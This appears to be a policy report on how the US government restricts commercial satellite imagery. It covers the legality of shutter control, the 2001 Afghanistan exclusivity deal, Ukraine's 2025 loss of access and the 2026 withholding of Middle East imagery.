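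The association's president, Barbara Cochran, made the constitutional argument when new regulations came out in 2000. *Remote Sensing Regulations Raise Concerns Among Industry Players*, in Space Business News, reports her view that the government must present evidence in court and win a ruling before it can block publication of information that may compromise foreign policy. The regulations set a much lower threshold and left the decision to the executive branch, which she called "fundamentally unconstitutional".

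Supreme Court decisions strongly support her argument. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, it refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government claimed that publication would harm national security, but the Court held that it had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint. Justice Stewart, who voted with the majority, would have required proof that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

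In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must promptly go to court and prove that the ban is justified. Under shutter control, the government orders the halt without going to a judge, and the company must instead sue to have a judge review it.

The government's first answer is that the company accepted the possibility of a halt when it took the licence. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing before publication. But Snepp had learned government secrets in a government job, whereas a satellite company takes its own pictures. The government also cannot always make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a permit.

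The government can also argue that taking a picture from orbit is conduct rather than speech. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), which upheld a ban on travel to Cuba, the Court said that the right to publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. A directive can stop a company from taking pictures or from selling those it already has. The argument is a good defence of an order to stop photographing a harbour, but a much weaker defence of an order not to sell existing pictures, because that order restricts only publication.

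Finally, the government can appeal to *Near* itself, where the Court said that a government at war could prevent publication of the sailing dates of troop ships or the number and location of troops. Satellite pictures can reveal this sort of information, but people disagree about how much the government must show to justify a halt. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics of shutter control want the government to prove that a halt would prevent loss of life. Supporters think national security is reason enough, even if officials cannot specify the danger in advance.

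Foreign policy is a weaker reason for a halt. The Congressional Research Service reports doubts about whether the 1992 Act allows one on that ground, and complaints that the term is too vague. One proposal was to replace it with the protection of American "diplomatic forces, installations, and operations". The Service thought this might leave out important considerations, such as international obligations. But a narrower ground would be much easier to defend in court, because "foreign policy" could cover pictures that merely embarrass an ally.

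A short halt to protect troops on the move would probably survive a legal challenge, particularly if it only stopped new photography. An order that banned the sale of existing pictures for months to avoid diplomatic trouble would probably fail. The system is most vulnerable because it doesn't involve a judge. Congress or Commerce could fix that by requiring the government to go to court within days of issuing an order.

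Exempting Tier 1 may also have improved the government's legal position. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A restraint is hard to justify when the public can get the same facts elsewhere, and in 2020 the government gave up the power to order halts in those cases.

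No court has ruled on shutter control. American courts decide actual disputes, and someone who sues over a power the government has never used against them will usually struggle to show an injury. A company under a directive could show one easily, but companies depend on the government for licences and revenue. News organisations have more reason to sue and less to lose, but a directive would not be addressed to them, so they would have to argue that it cut them off from a company willing to sell them images.

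### What companies feared in 2000

The 2000 regulations took effect on 30 August. Space Imaging had the most immediate reason to worry, because its Ikonos satellite was already in orbit, while its rivals OrbImage and EarthWatch had not yet launched theirs. Space Imaging's chief executive, John Copple, told Space Business News that the rules were "extensive and potentially beyond the scope" of the policy they were supposed to carry out.

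Industry sources complained that the regulations set no standard for how political appointees would decide that a threat existed, and no limit on how long a halt could last. This made it hard to forecast revenue, sign contracts or keep customers. The Congressional Research Service later said that buyers might also worry about losing access to pictures during a national emergency.

How much this mattered depended on the customer. A crop forecaster loses almost nothing if pictures of a naval base disappear for a week. A halt covering a circle 100 km across would block about 7,900 square kilometres, a little over 1% of what a satellite like WorldView-3 can photograph in a day. But a television network or a foreign defence ministry wants pictures precisely where and when a halt is most likely. The ministry would also have to consider that Washington might cut it off during a dispute with its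 country.

Under the 2006 regulations, a foreign partner that wanted data directly from an American satellite had to sign a contract, reviewed by NOAA, that let the satellite's operator apply any restrictions the US government imposed. The partner therefore agreed in writing that Washington could interrupt its supply, which made the risk hard to ignore. A French supplier required no such clause, though the French government could presumably have put pressure on it too.

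John Baker, an analyst at RAND, was more relaxed. He told Space Business News that the regulations at least assured companies that the government would follow a set process. He expected officials to be very reluctant to specify when they would order a halt, and thought nobody would know how the rules worked until a major security crisis.

The fears seem to have been real but exaggerated. Foreign governments were still major customers of GeoEye in 2009, so the threat of a halt had not driven them all away. We cannot tell how much more they would have bought without that threat.

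### A power without a record of use

In January 2002 the Congressional Research Service said that the government had not invoked shutter control. There seems to be no public record of a formal order since then, through the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and up to 2026, when the government asked companies to withhold pictures of the Middle East.

This does not quite prove that the government has never ordered a halt. The regulations do not require it to publish a directive, and a small one could go unnoticed. If a single company skipped a remote airfield for two days, its customers might assume that clouds had blocked the view. A broad or long halt would be much harder to hide, because journalists and researchers would notice the missing pictures. The government has therefore probably never used the power on a large scale.

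Legal risk is one explanation for why officials never ordered a halt. The Congressional Research Service expected any such order to be challenged in court. If the government had lost, it could have lost the power altogether, while an untested power could still lead companies to cooperate. But the government would probably have won a challenge to a brief halt meant to protect troops, so legal risk explains why officials avoided broad orders better than it explains why they issued none.

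Another possible reason is that a halt would hurt an industry the government was trying to build. The Congressional Research Service warned that an order could cause a company "severe financial harm". This was a serious concern in 2001, when the industry was still unprofitable and the Pentagon wanted the companies to survive as suppliers. It matters less for the large companies of the 2020s, though a long halt could still ruin a young company with a few satellites and one main market.

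Foreign competition is a good explanation for why the government has not used shutter control in recent years, but a poor one for 2001. When the war in Afghanistan began, Ikonos had almost no foreign competition at its resolution, so an order to one company would have kept most buyers from getting pictures that sharp. That was when the government was most likely to use shutter control. By 2020, foreign competition was so strong that NOAA exempted Tier 1 because of it.

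The best explanation is probably that officials had easier ways to restrict imagery. In 2001 the government bought exclusive rights to Ikonos pictures of the Afghan war zone, which kept them off the market while paying the company. Standing licence conditions also helped. The 24-hour hold, which by 2006 NOAA applied to satellites sharper than 0.82 m, gave moving forces much of the protection of an emergency order without anyone having to declare an emergency. The legal risk and commercial harm of ordering a halt made these alternatives more attractive.

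The Congressional Research Service doubted that the government could always buy the imagery instead, and thought that it would otherwise have to order a halt. It did not consider that officials might ask a company to stop voluntarily. A company in Tier 2 or 3 that receives such a request knows that an order could follow. Since 2020, a company in Tier 1 has been able to refuse without facing a directive, though it may still worry about its government contracts. The Office of Space Commerce described the aim of the 2020 rule as "hyper-tailored" shutter control for emergencies, but the rule left officials with no power to order a halt for ordinary optical pictures of the kind that foreign firms also sell.

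## Buying exclusivity and the leverage of the main customer

In October 2001, as American aircraft began bombing Afghanistan, the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of the country. It bought them under an ordinary contract that Space Imaging, the owner of the Ikonos satellite, could have refused.

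### The Afghan contract of 2001

The terms appear in *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. Space Imaging promised that it "will not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else. The deal took effect on 7 October but covered every Ikonos picture of the region since 11 September. Patterson (2001), in *For Their Eyes Only*, reported that exclusivity cost $1.9 million a month and the pictures cost another $20 per square kilometre, with a minimum order of 10,000 square kilometres. She also reported that the contract covered a second country, which nobody would name.

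The minimum order of pictures cost $200,000, which brought the monthly bill to at least $2.1 million with the $1.9 million exclusivity fee. This is consistent with the figure of at least $2 million in The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky*. Most of the money therefore paid for keeping other buyers out. Pictures of all of Afghanistan, about 650,000 square kilometres, would have cost $13 million at $20 per square kilometre, but the agency could keep everyone else from buying them for $1.9 million a month. Ikonos images sold for up to $3,000 each, according to FlightGlobal, so the fee equalled more than 600 sales a month at the top price, probably far more than news organisations would have bought.

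Space Imaging had good reason to accept, since it was losing money. Its chief executive, John Copple, said the company had started the talks. The two sides had been discussing guaranteed access and a volume discount since August, and by 1 October the company had noticed that NIMA was buying huge amounts of imagery. Buying on that scale explains why NIMA wanted a bulk contract, but not why it wanted to keep the pictures from everyone else. A Pentagon spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Ken McClellan, told Patterson that the Taliban could use whatever CNN and other news organisations showed.

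Journalists suspected another motive. Simpson, in *Coverage of Terrorism*, relays a report by Duncan Campbell of the Guardian that officials decided on the purchase around 10 October and backdated it. News organisations had just tried to buy images of Daruta, where bombing had reportedly killed many civilians, though the Pentagon said it had hit Taliban training camps there. The backdating is plausible, because the deal reached back to 11 September, but Copple's account of the talks explains the purchase without reference to Daruta. Officials may have had both motives.

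The press and human rights groups lost an independent way to check what the bombs had hit. NIMA could still choose to share the pictures with coalition forces, other governments and aid organisations, and it could choose which ones the public saw. Simpson describes a pair of images the Pentagon cleared for release, which show a wrecked airfield near Kandahar with the homes around it intact. A resolution cap reduces the detail in all pictures, whether flattering or embarrassing, but the owner of exclusive rights can choose to release only the flattering ones.

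NIMA renewed the deal in November for another month. UPI (2001) reported that the agency would keep the images from the public until at least 5 January 2002, while Patterson wrote that its rights lasted for ever. The accounts may differ because the contract gave NIMA an option to buy the data outright for one cent per square kilometre, or about $6,500 for the whole country. The deal lapsed on 5 December, and in January the agency decided against renewing it because "the situation had changed" in Afghanistan, according to *News briefs* (2002). If the fee was the same in the second month, the two months cost at least $4.2 million.

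### Why there was no lawsuit, and why one seller mattered

An order to stop selling the images would probably have led to a First Amendment case, since broadcasters had promised to challenge the first use of shutter control. The exclusivity contract gave them little to challenge, because Space Imaging had agreed to it.

Reporters Without Borders called the deal "disguised censorship". Ernest Miller, writing in a Yale law newsletter that Simpson quotes, called it shutter control by a means the regulations did not list. Miller had a point, because NIMA did not have to meet the limits on area and time that applied to a shutter control order. The deal covered imagery of all of one country and an unknown amount of another.

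The purchase worked because no other company was selling 1 m images. The French government issued a decree forbidding its own supplier, Spot Image, to sell pictures of Afghanistan and became the only customer for them, FlightGlobal reported. That left EROS 1A, a satellite whose part-Israeli owner still sold pictures about two weeks after taking them. The Congressional Research Service put the satellite's resolution at 1.8 m. The box around a fighter aircraft would cover about 46 pixels in such an image, compared with 150 at 1 m. An enemy could therefore still buy a picture of an airfield, but could not use it to find out which aircraft were there that day.

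Ikonos was about to lose its monopoly. On 18 October DigitalGlobe launched QuickBird, which could take images at 0.61 m and was due to enter service in mid-January. A NIMA spokeswoman told Patterson that, as far as she knew, the agency had not approached DigitalGlobe. NIMA's contract with Space Imaging lapsed before QuickBird was ready, so the agency never needed a price from a second seller.

The second seller could have demanded a high price. Once the government has paid one company to keep its images off the market, any other company with similar images can make that payment worthless by selling its own. With several sellers, each would want to sign last, when it could demand the most.

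### What the same purchase would require now

If Washington wanted exclusive rights today to sharp imagery of a country the size of Afghanistan, it would first need deals with three American optical companies, Planet, BlackSky and Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence), which operates the WorldView satellites. It would also need deals with radar companies, which hardly mattered in 2001, when the main civilian radar satellite had a resolution of 8 m. Three are based in the United States, including the American arm of the Finnish company ICEYE, according to Breaking Defense's *Hell of a body blow* (2025). Airbus brings the number of likely willing sellers to seven.

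Consumer prices have risen by roughly 85% since 2001, so Space Imaging's fee would be about $3.5 million a month in today's money. If all seven companies accepted that amount, the bill would be about $25 million a month.

That is probably too low, because each company now has much more to sell. Ikonos could photograph a given place about once a day at best and collected up to 200,000 square kilometres a day worldwide, according to Space Daily's *Pentagon Contracts With Space Imaging For More Pics* (2003). Vantor has about ten satellites, collects about 7 million square kilometres a day and can photograph the same place 12 to 15 times a day, according to a Russian-language news report from late 2026. If the fee rose in line with the number of daily opportunities, Vantor alone would cost:

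12 to 15 × $3.5 million = $42 million to $53 million a month

If the other six companies together cost as much as Vantor, the total would be $84 million to $105 million. A reasonable range is therefore $25 million to $100 million a month, roughly 7 to 29 times the 2001 fee after inflation. The estimate leaves out the cost of the pictures and any premium a company could charge by holding out. It also depends heavily on the assumed number of daily opportunities, since a customer who wants one picture a day gains little from the other eleven.

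The Pentagon could afford either figure for a few months, but some companies would not sell at any price. Vedda listed foreign systems with a resolution of 1 m or better whose images he expected to reach buyers outside their own country's security services. By early 2017, ten countries, including Russia and China, had launched 20 such optical systems. Neither of those two governments has much reason to let its companies help hide American forces. Even if Washington spent $100 million a month, other buyers could still get images from systems such as the Chinese group of 23 satellites. Those images are about as sharp as the ones Washington bought up in 2001, and they are taken more often.

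### How the government became the main customer

Even before the Afghan war, the American industry depended on federal purchases. In the summer of 2001, NIMA said it wanted a strong commercial industry but could not afford as many images as it would like. The Congressional Research Service reported that companies had warned they would struggle to finance their next satellites without federal money. After the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon asked for $1 billion for commercial imagery from a $40 billion emergency fund.

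In January 2003 NIMA signed the ClearView contracts with Space Imaging and DigitalGlobe. Flight International reported an initial $120 million for Space Imaging and $96 million for DigitalGlobe, with each contract potentially worth $500 million. According to SpaceNews, Space Imaging's $120 million was a guaranteed minimum over three years, which works out to about $3.3 million a month for images from anywhere in the world. The exclusive rights to images of Afghanistan and a second, unnamed area had cost more than half as much per month. If DigitalGlobe's sum also covered three years, the two contracts were worth $72 million a year, about a quarter of the $300 million that was the Congressional Research Service's narrowest estimate of the industry's worldwide revenue.

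President Bush's imagery policy, which followed in April 2003, made NIMA chiefly responsible for buying commercial imagery for all national security purposes and, in consultation with the State Department, for foreign policy purposes. Civilian agencies had to coordinate with NIMA when they bought images restricted by licence to approved users. Companies that wanted business from the government's largest imagery budget now had to satisfy a single agency, NIMA.

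According to the policy text that Vedda quotes, the government could also require safeguards beyond any restrictions in the licence as a condition of using a company's images. Companies were willing to adapt, and in 2001 Copple had already offered to build special features for the government into Space Imaging's next satellites if the government committed before launch.

Later contracts, NextView and EnhancedView, continued the arrangement. The National Reconnaissance Office now buys optical images through its Electro-Optical Commercial Layer programme. GeoEye expected 55% of its 2009 revenue to come from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency alone, and this is still the best figure for how much a leading company came to depend on government money. Vantor's current share is harder to establish because the company is privately owned and does not have to publish it.

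The radar companies most clearly depend on the government. In April 2025 David Gauthier, a former head of commercial programmes at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Breaking Defense that the government had ordered extensive radar imagery of Ukraine from these companies, largely with money from a 2024 aid bill. The three firms based in the United States had only short-term contracts with the National Reconnaissance Office. They could in theory replace lost government orders with sales to businesses or foreign governments, but business demand had grown slowly and executives complained that export controls held back foreign sales. The government was therefore their main source of income and also limited their alternatives.

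### Ukraine's access in March 2025

The American government, a large customer for commercial satellite images, also shares the images it buys with more than 55 partner countries through a portal called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD). The portal has over 400,000 users, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Maxar hosted it, and Ukraine's armed forces used it to plan routes, choose targets and assess damage.

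On 5 March 2025 the director of the CIA said that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, a step widely seen as pressure to negotiate with Russia. Ukrainian users then received notices that their GEGD accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request". On 7 March Maxar and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency confirmed that the government had suspended the accounts. American and Ukrainian negotiators met in Jeddah on 11 March, and users reported the next day that their access was returning, according to Zadorozhnyy in *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*.

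The State Department probably did not impose a complete ban on American companies supplying satellite data to Ukraine, although Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) claimed that it had. Several companies told Breaking Defense that nobody had stopped them from photographing Ukraine, and that Kyiv could still buy from them directly. Maxar's *Statement* (2025) said that the company had changed nothing for its direct customers, which did not include Ukraine. Maxar had a commercial interest in saying so, but *EUSI Confirms Uninterrupted Satellite Imagery Support for Ukraine and European Security* (2025), from its Munich reseller European Space Imaging, supported its account by announcing that deliveries to Ukraine were continuing.

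Soldiers noticed the loss but coped. An intelligence officer working on Russia's Kursk region told the Washington Post that Ukrainian forces would lose some speed and accuracy. "It's not decisive, but it's definitely an inconvenience", he said, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025). A soldier near Pokrovsk said the service had "simply disappeared" but that this was not a tragedy. Dmitro Khmara, a Ukrainian space entrepreneur, said in Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives satellite images from several sources* that the country had enough data from Planet, Airbus and ICEYE, and that other firms could still buy Maxar's images and analyse them for Ukraine.

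These reactions show that a five-day gap did little harm, but a longer one might have done much more. According to Via Satellite (2025), ICEYE could supply enough radar images, but no European company could replace the missing high-resolution optical ones.

The suspension also gave customers a reason to look elsewhere. Within days the European Union was considering its own network of military imaging satellites, according to a Financial Times report cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *EU explores possibility of creating its own network of reconnaissance satellites* (2025). Joost Elstak, a vice-president of ICEYE, said in C4ISRNET's *ICEYE sees role as Europe's defense space intelligence linchpin* (2025) that "you can't rely on just one node". His argument is sound, though he has a commercial interest in making it because ICEYE sells an alternative.

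In October 2026 Ukraine fared worse with Starshield, a satellite communications network that SpaceX operates for the Pentagon. A defence official in Kyiv said that new limits on it had disrupted several critical missions, according to an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH as *Ukraine faces loss of key US-affiliated satellite support*. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that the American government owned the system and decided on any limits.

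### An order, a purchase and a favour

In 2001 the government paid for the right to exclude others from imagery, and in 2025 it stopped sharing imagery it had already paid for. It did not need its licensing powers in either case. It can also benefit when a company chooses to withhold images without being ordered or paid to. These methods differ in who bears the burden and who can object.

| | Order under a licence | Exclusive purchase | Voluntary withholding |
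|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The company and its other customers | Taxpayers and the company's other customers | The company and its other customers |
| What outsiders can see | Perhaps nothing, since officials need not publish the order | A contract and a payment, though officials may keep the price secret | Whatever the company tells its customers |
| Who can stop it | The White House or a court | The company, by refusing, or Congress, by cutting the budget | The company, by refusing |
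| When it ends | When officials lift it | When either side declines to renew | When the company changes its mind |

Unlike an order or a favour, a purchase costs the government money, which acts as a safeguard. NIMA had a reason every month to ask whether hiding Afghanistan was still worth $1.9 million, and it let the contract lapse after two months. A purchase is also fairly visible. *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone* (Lumpkin, 2001) reports that NIMA had confirmed the deal, though not the price, by 15 October 2001.

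Voluntary withholding has the weakest legal check. A court can step in if officials coerce a company into suppressing speech, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), but officials are allowed to ask and persuade. They may not need to ask a company that gets half of its revenue from the government, because it can work out for itself what might endanger the next contract. Vedda observes that no customer expects an imagery company to undermine the country that licenses it and is probably one of its best customers.

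Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is holding back images to protect soldiers, avoid bad publicity or keep a customer happy, because its public statement would be much the same in each case. When Vantor restricted its Middle East images in March 2026, it said that no government had required it to, according to Interfax's *Vantor вслед за Planet Labs ограничила доступ к своим снимкам Ближнего Востока*. That could be true even if Vantor was also thinking about its largest customer. Space Imaging's spokesman, Gary Napier, was unusually open about mixed motives in 2001, when he told Patterson that the Afghan deal was "a sound business decision" and also a chance to meet a national need.

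## The withholding of Middle East imagery in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and American bases in the Gulf. For the first week, outsiders could follow much of the war through images from Planet, a San Francisco company whose 200-odd satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day. On 2 March CNN showed a still-smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon gave details of the attack. The next day the New York Times published a first list of damage to American sites across the Gulf. Several news organisations then showed that American forces had probably hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Much of the imagery came from Planet, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), the Columbia Journalism Review's account of the episode.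 Planet began withholding images on 6 March.

### From four days to no end date

Planet's customers normally get a picture within hours of the satellite's pass, according to AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). The hold of 6 March delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq, Kuwait and "adjacent conflict zones" by four days, but did not name Iran. A few days later, Planet extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet sent the second notice on 9 March, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026); a company spokesperson gave CBS News the note, though AFP dates it to 10 March and CJR to 11 March.

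In that note, Planet cited "genuine concerns of use of Planet data over Iran". It wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied and NATO-partner personnel and civilians. The company had consulted experts inside and outside government, but its spokesperson said the change was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

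On 4 April Planet emailed its customers again, saying the government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" in a designated area. Planet said it would comply, starting with images taken on 9 March, and expected the policy to last until the war ended. It said the government had made the request for "safety and operational security reasons", according to a New York Times report relayed by TheWrap.

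| From | Planet's rule | Newest picture an ordinary customer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6 March | No hold | Hours old |
| 6 March | Four-day delay in the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones | 4 days old |
| About 9 March | 14-day delay, with all of Iran and nearby allied bases added | 14 days old |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold, backdated to 9 March | 26 days old, and a day older every day |
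| About 3 July | Nearly 800 sites in Iran reopened | About 116 days old in places still closed |

Planet's decision on 4 April to backdate the restriction is odd. If the 14-day delay had worked as announced, customers could already see images taken up to about 21 March, so Planet was withdrawing about twelve days of images that adversaries had already had a chance to buy.

Reports differ on which part of the government made the request. BBC's *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes* reports that the Pentagon asked Planet in March to restrict images, while SatNews' *Pentagon Enforces Commercial Satellite Blackout Over Middle East War Zone* (2026) attributes a formal request to the White House. If the BBC's date is right, Planet may have been acting on a request when it called the 14-day delay its own decision. Planet denied only a "directive or requirement", which does not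 rule out a request. But the BBC may have conflated the events of March and April. The Pentagon told Reuters that it does not comment on intelligence-related matters, and CJR got no explanation from the White House, the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies.

### Who could still get pictures

Under a new system it called "managed access", Planet would release images of the closed area case by case, for "urgent, mission-critical requirements or in the public interest". This wording let the company decide what qualified. The hold affected newspapers, insurers, commodity traders and aid organisations, since they all used the same archive. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations about their conduct, wrote to Planet about the policy in May and got no reply.

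Planet would not say how large the closed area was. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, tested its own access and found most of the Middle East blocked, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza, according to Antena 3's *Orientul Mijlociu, „în beznă”*, a Romanian retelling of the BBC's report. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation thought no one had closed off such a large region before (Gohd 2026, *'It probably will start a precedent'*).

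The hold also covered fairly low-resolution images. According to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack, Planet withheld images from both its SkySat satellites (sharper than 1 m) and its PlanetScope satellites (3 to 5 m). At 3 m, a car covers about one pixel and a box drawn around a fighter aircraft covers about 17, so an analyst might notice that aircraft had arrived but could hardly identify them. For Israel, the hold went further than the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment ever had, because even the amendment's old 2 m limit allowed images at PlanetScope's resolution. PlanetScope is useful to an enemy mainly because its daily coverage lets a customer search for changes without knowing in advance where to look.

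Vantor, which sells much sharper pictures, used a different method. In wartime it may limit who can order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces are operating or places that adversaries are attacking. Vantor told The Spokesman-Review that the decision was its own and that it would not delay the pictures of Iran it gives to journalists. It also said it had never given news organisations pictures of American or allied forces. Early in March, a Vantor executive wrote on the company's blog that widely available imagery makes it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening". Within days, Vantor stopped its occasional releases of pictures from the Gulf, according to CJR.

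Vantor's account does not fit well with Planet's. Planet wrote that the government had asked "all" providers, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). In other statements, Vantor denied only an "explicit" or "specific" request. Planet may have been repeating what officials told it without knowing whom else they had asked. Officials may also have seen no need to ask Vantor, since its standing policy already protected American bases. Under either explanation, both companies could have been telling the truth. BlackSky declined to comment to CJR, and three smaller companies, ICEYE, Satellogic and Capella Space, did not answer.

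### Whether an order was available

Since 2020, the US government has been unable to impose shutter control on Tier 1 satellites, meaning those whose pictures have a foreign substitute. AFP reported that American law lets the government restrict any American company that operates high-resolution satellites, which was true only before that change.

Neither Planet nor Vantor mentioned a tier in its statements, but their tiers can reasonably be guessed from the definitions in the 2020 rule. Several foreign companies sell pictures sharper than 1 m, which would put Planet's SkySat satellites in Tier 1. Airbus's Pléiades Neo satellites collect at about 0.3 m, similar to Vantor's sharpest pictures. So the government probably could not have ordered either company to stop selling ordinary sharp pictures of the Gulf. However, Vantor's newest satellites might fall in a higher-numbered tier because the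 company can photograph a place many times a day.

PlanetScope is the most likely exception. CJR calls Planet's daily coverage unparalleled among commercial satellites. The Chinese group of 23 satellites can return to a single harbour more often, so its pictures might satisfy a customer watching that harbour, but not one scanning a whole region for anything new. If Commerce agreed that no foreign firm offers a substitute, PlanetScope would be in Tier 2 or 3, and the government could have ordered Planet to withhold PlanetScope pictures but not its sharper ones.

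This may explain why officials made a request instead of issuing an order. A request could cover every provider and every kind of image, whatever the tier. It also avoided the requirement that a formal order be limited to the smallest area and shortest period. An order withholding images of most of the Middle East with no end date would have been hard to justify under that requirement, and a company or news organisation might have sued. Officials would have had good reasons to prefer a request even if every satellite had been in Tier 2.

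Planet could legally have refused, but it has large government contracts, and its defence and intelligence business had grown by more than 50% in the previous year. Bill Greer, a former Maxar employee who co-founded the non-profit satellite project Common Space, told the BBC that commercial incentives had produced compliance without a legal mandate. He thought there was very little difference between voluntary and involuntary compliance when a company's regulator was also its biggest customer.

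Companies had withheld images before 2026. Planet and Maxar limited or delayed images of Gaza after October 2023, and in May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, director of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 limits were business as usual and that "the only difference now is that the public knows about it". He is right about the method, but the area and duration were new. The public knew about the request mainly because Planet described it in an email to organizations that supply news and data to thousands of people, which a more cautious company might not have done.

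### What reopened and what stayed closed

In early July, Planet restored access to its images of nearly 800 sites in Iran. The BBC and analysts at Janes, a military intelligence company, used them to examine the damage around Bushehr and Isfahan. They found wrecked aircraft, sunken ships, ruined ammunition stores and cratered runways, some of which Iran had already repaired, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Videos had already shown that these places had been attacked, but not how much of each had been destroyed. The restrictions stayed in place for most of the region, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua.

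In the same month, Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme, held back images of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours at Washington's request, according to an Economist newsletter retold by Internazionale. The US does not license Copernicus, which publishes its images free of charge. Libnanews' *Images satellites : l’UE confirme des restrictions* (2026) reports that in November the EU confirmed restrictions on its own satellite images, after an investigation had documented a 24-hour lag for Gaza and the West Bank. A day's delay does little harm to most research, but it shows that a government request can delay even free images from a foreign supplier.

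Access improved somewhat in the autumn. *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, which the reseller Apollo Mapping sent to customers on 6 October, reported that the zones where it could not deliver high-resolution images had "shrunk significantly". Those zones had included places in Europe and North America as well as the Middle East. Planet also supplied at least one recent image from the Gulf, which was taken at a Saudi airport on 18 September and appeared in a November article by Abdel-Ghani.

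But on 30 November Planet's limits still affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). On 2 December, nine months after the first four-day delay, the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, citing the New York Times, reported that companies were still limiting access to Middle East images at the government's request.

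### What Iran could see anyway

CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. This is limited evidence that they had not, because a hostile buyer would use an intermediary, and neither the buyer nor the seller would want to publicise the sale. The evidence that Iran had other sources of imagery is much stronger.

Iran published satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on American and allied sites. Washington Post reporters compared them with older Planet images and lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, and concluded that they were genuine. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Only ten of the structures were missing from the Iranian images, though this may overstate Iran's coverage because the reporters started from what Iran had chosen to show. The images do show that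 Iran could inspect American bases from orbit after attacking them. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that the Iranians had "actually quite good targeting of their own".

At least some of Iran's capability appears to have come from China. More reports in *Nvidia chips trained Chinese satellite AI linked to Iran's attacks* that the Financial Times obtained leaked Iranian military documents in April 2026. The documents show that the Revolutionary Guards bought a satellite called TEE-01B in September 2024, after China had put it into orbit. In March 2026, the satellite photographed important American sites before and after Iranian attacks on bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. One of the attacks damaged five refuelling aircraft.

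On 8 May the United States sanctioned suppliers that it accused of giving Iran satellite images for use against American forces. CJR lists three Chinese firms, while More lists four entities. Both counts could be right if one of the four was not a Chinese firm. The suppliers included Chang Guang, which runs China's largest commercial satellite network, and MizarVision, which had published pictures of American military activity during the war. Washington had already sanctioned Chang Guang in 2023 for supplying images to Russia, so another round was unlikely to stop it. China's Foreign Ministry called the Financial Times report untrue.

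The headlines overstate what the documents show. A photograph taken before an attack may have helped to plan it, or it may have been one of many routine pictures of a base whose location was well known. Nobody outside the governments and companies involved can say which pictures reached Iranian commanders in time to be useful, or whether the pictures Iran released publicly came from TEE-01B, another Chinese satellite or Russia.

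American images could still have helped Iran. An expert quoted in the BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* thought Western commercial data would be "enormously valuable" to Iran for striking targets and judging the results. A single satellite cannot match the daily coverage of Planet's fleet, so the first delays probably denied Iran some timely images, if it had been buying them or would have started.

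The benefit of the indefinite hold over the 14-day delay is less clear. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem". That is nearly right, but an attacker can still use an old picture to infer what has not been repaired. If a strike knocks out a radar that takes months to replace, a three-week-old picture of the wreck is still useful. However, Iran's own pictures already showed damaged radars, so the longer hold could have hidden only what those pictures missed.

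The war is a poor test of whether the hold worked. Iran struck at least 31 American military and diplomatic sites in eight countries, and attacks continued for months, according to a CBS investigation summarised in JFeed's *'60 Minutes': Iran hit at least 31 US sites* (2026). The hold clearly did not prevent Iran from finding targets. It might have made some attacks less accurate, but there is no public evidence either way.

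### Protection or embarrassment

Several experts doubted that the government's main aim was to protect troops. Lair guessed that officials were reacting to embarrassing revelations, such as the deaths of the schoolgirls and of American service members. Samson thought the hold affected the American public's understanding more than it affected the battlefield. Greer told CJR that he would like to believe the official reason but the administration's conduct had persuaded him otherwise.

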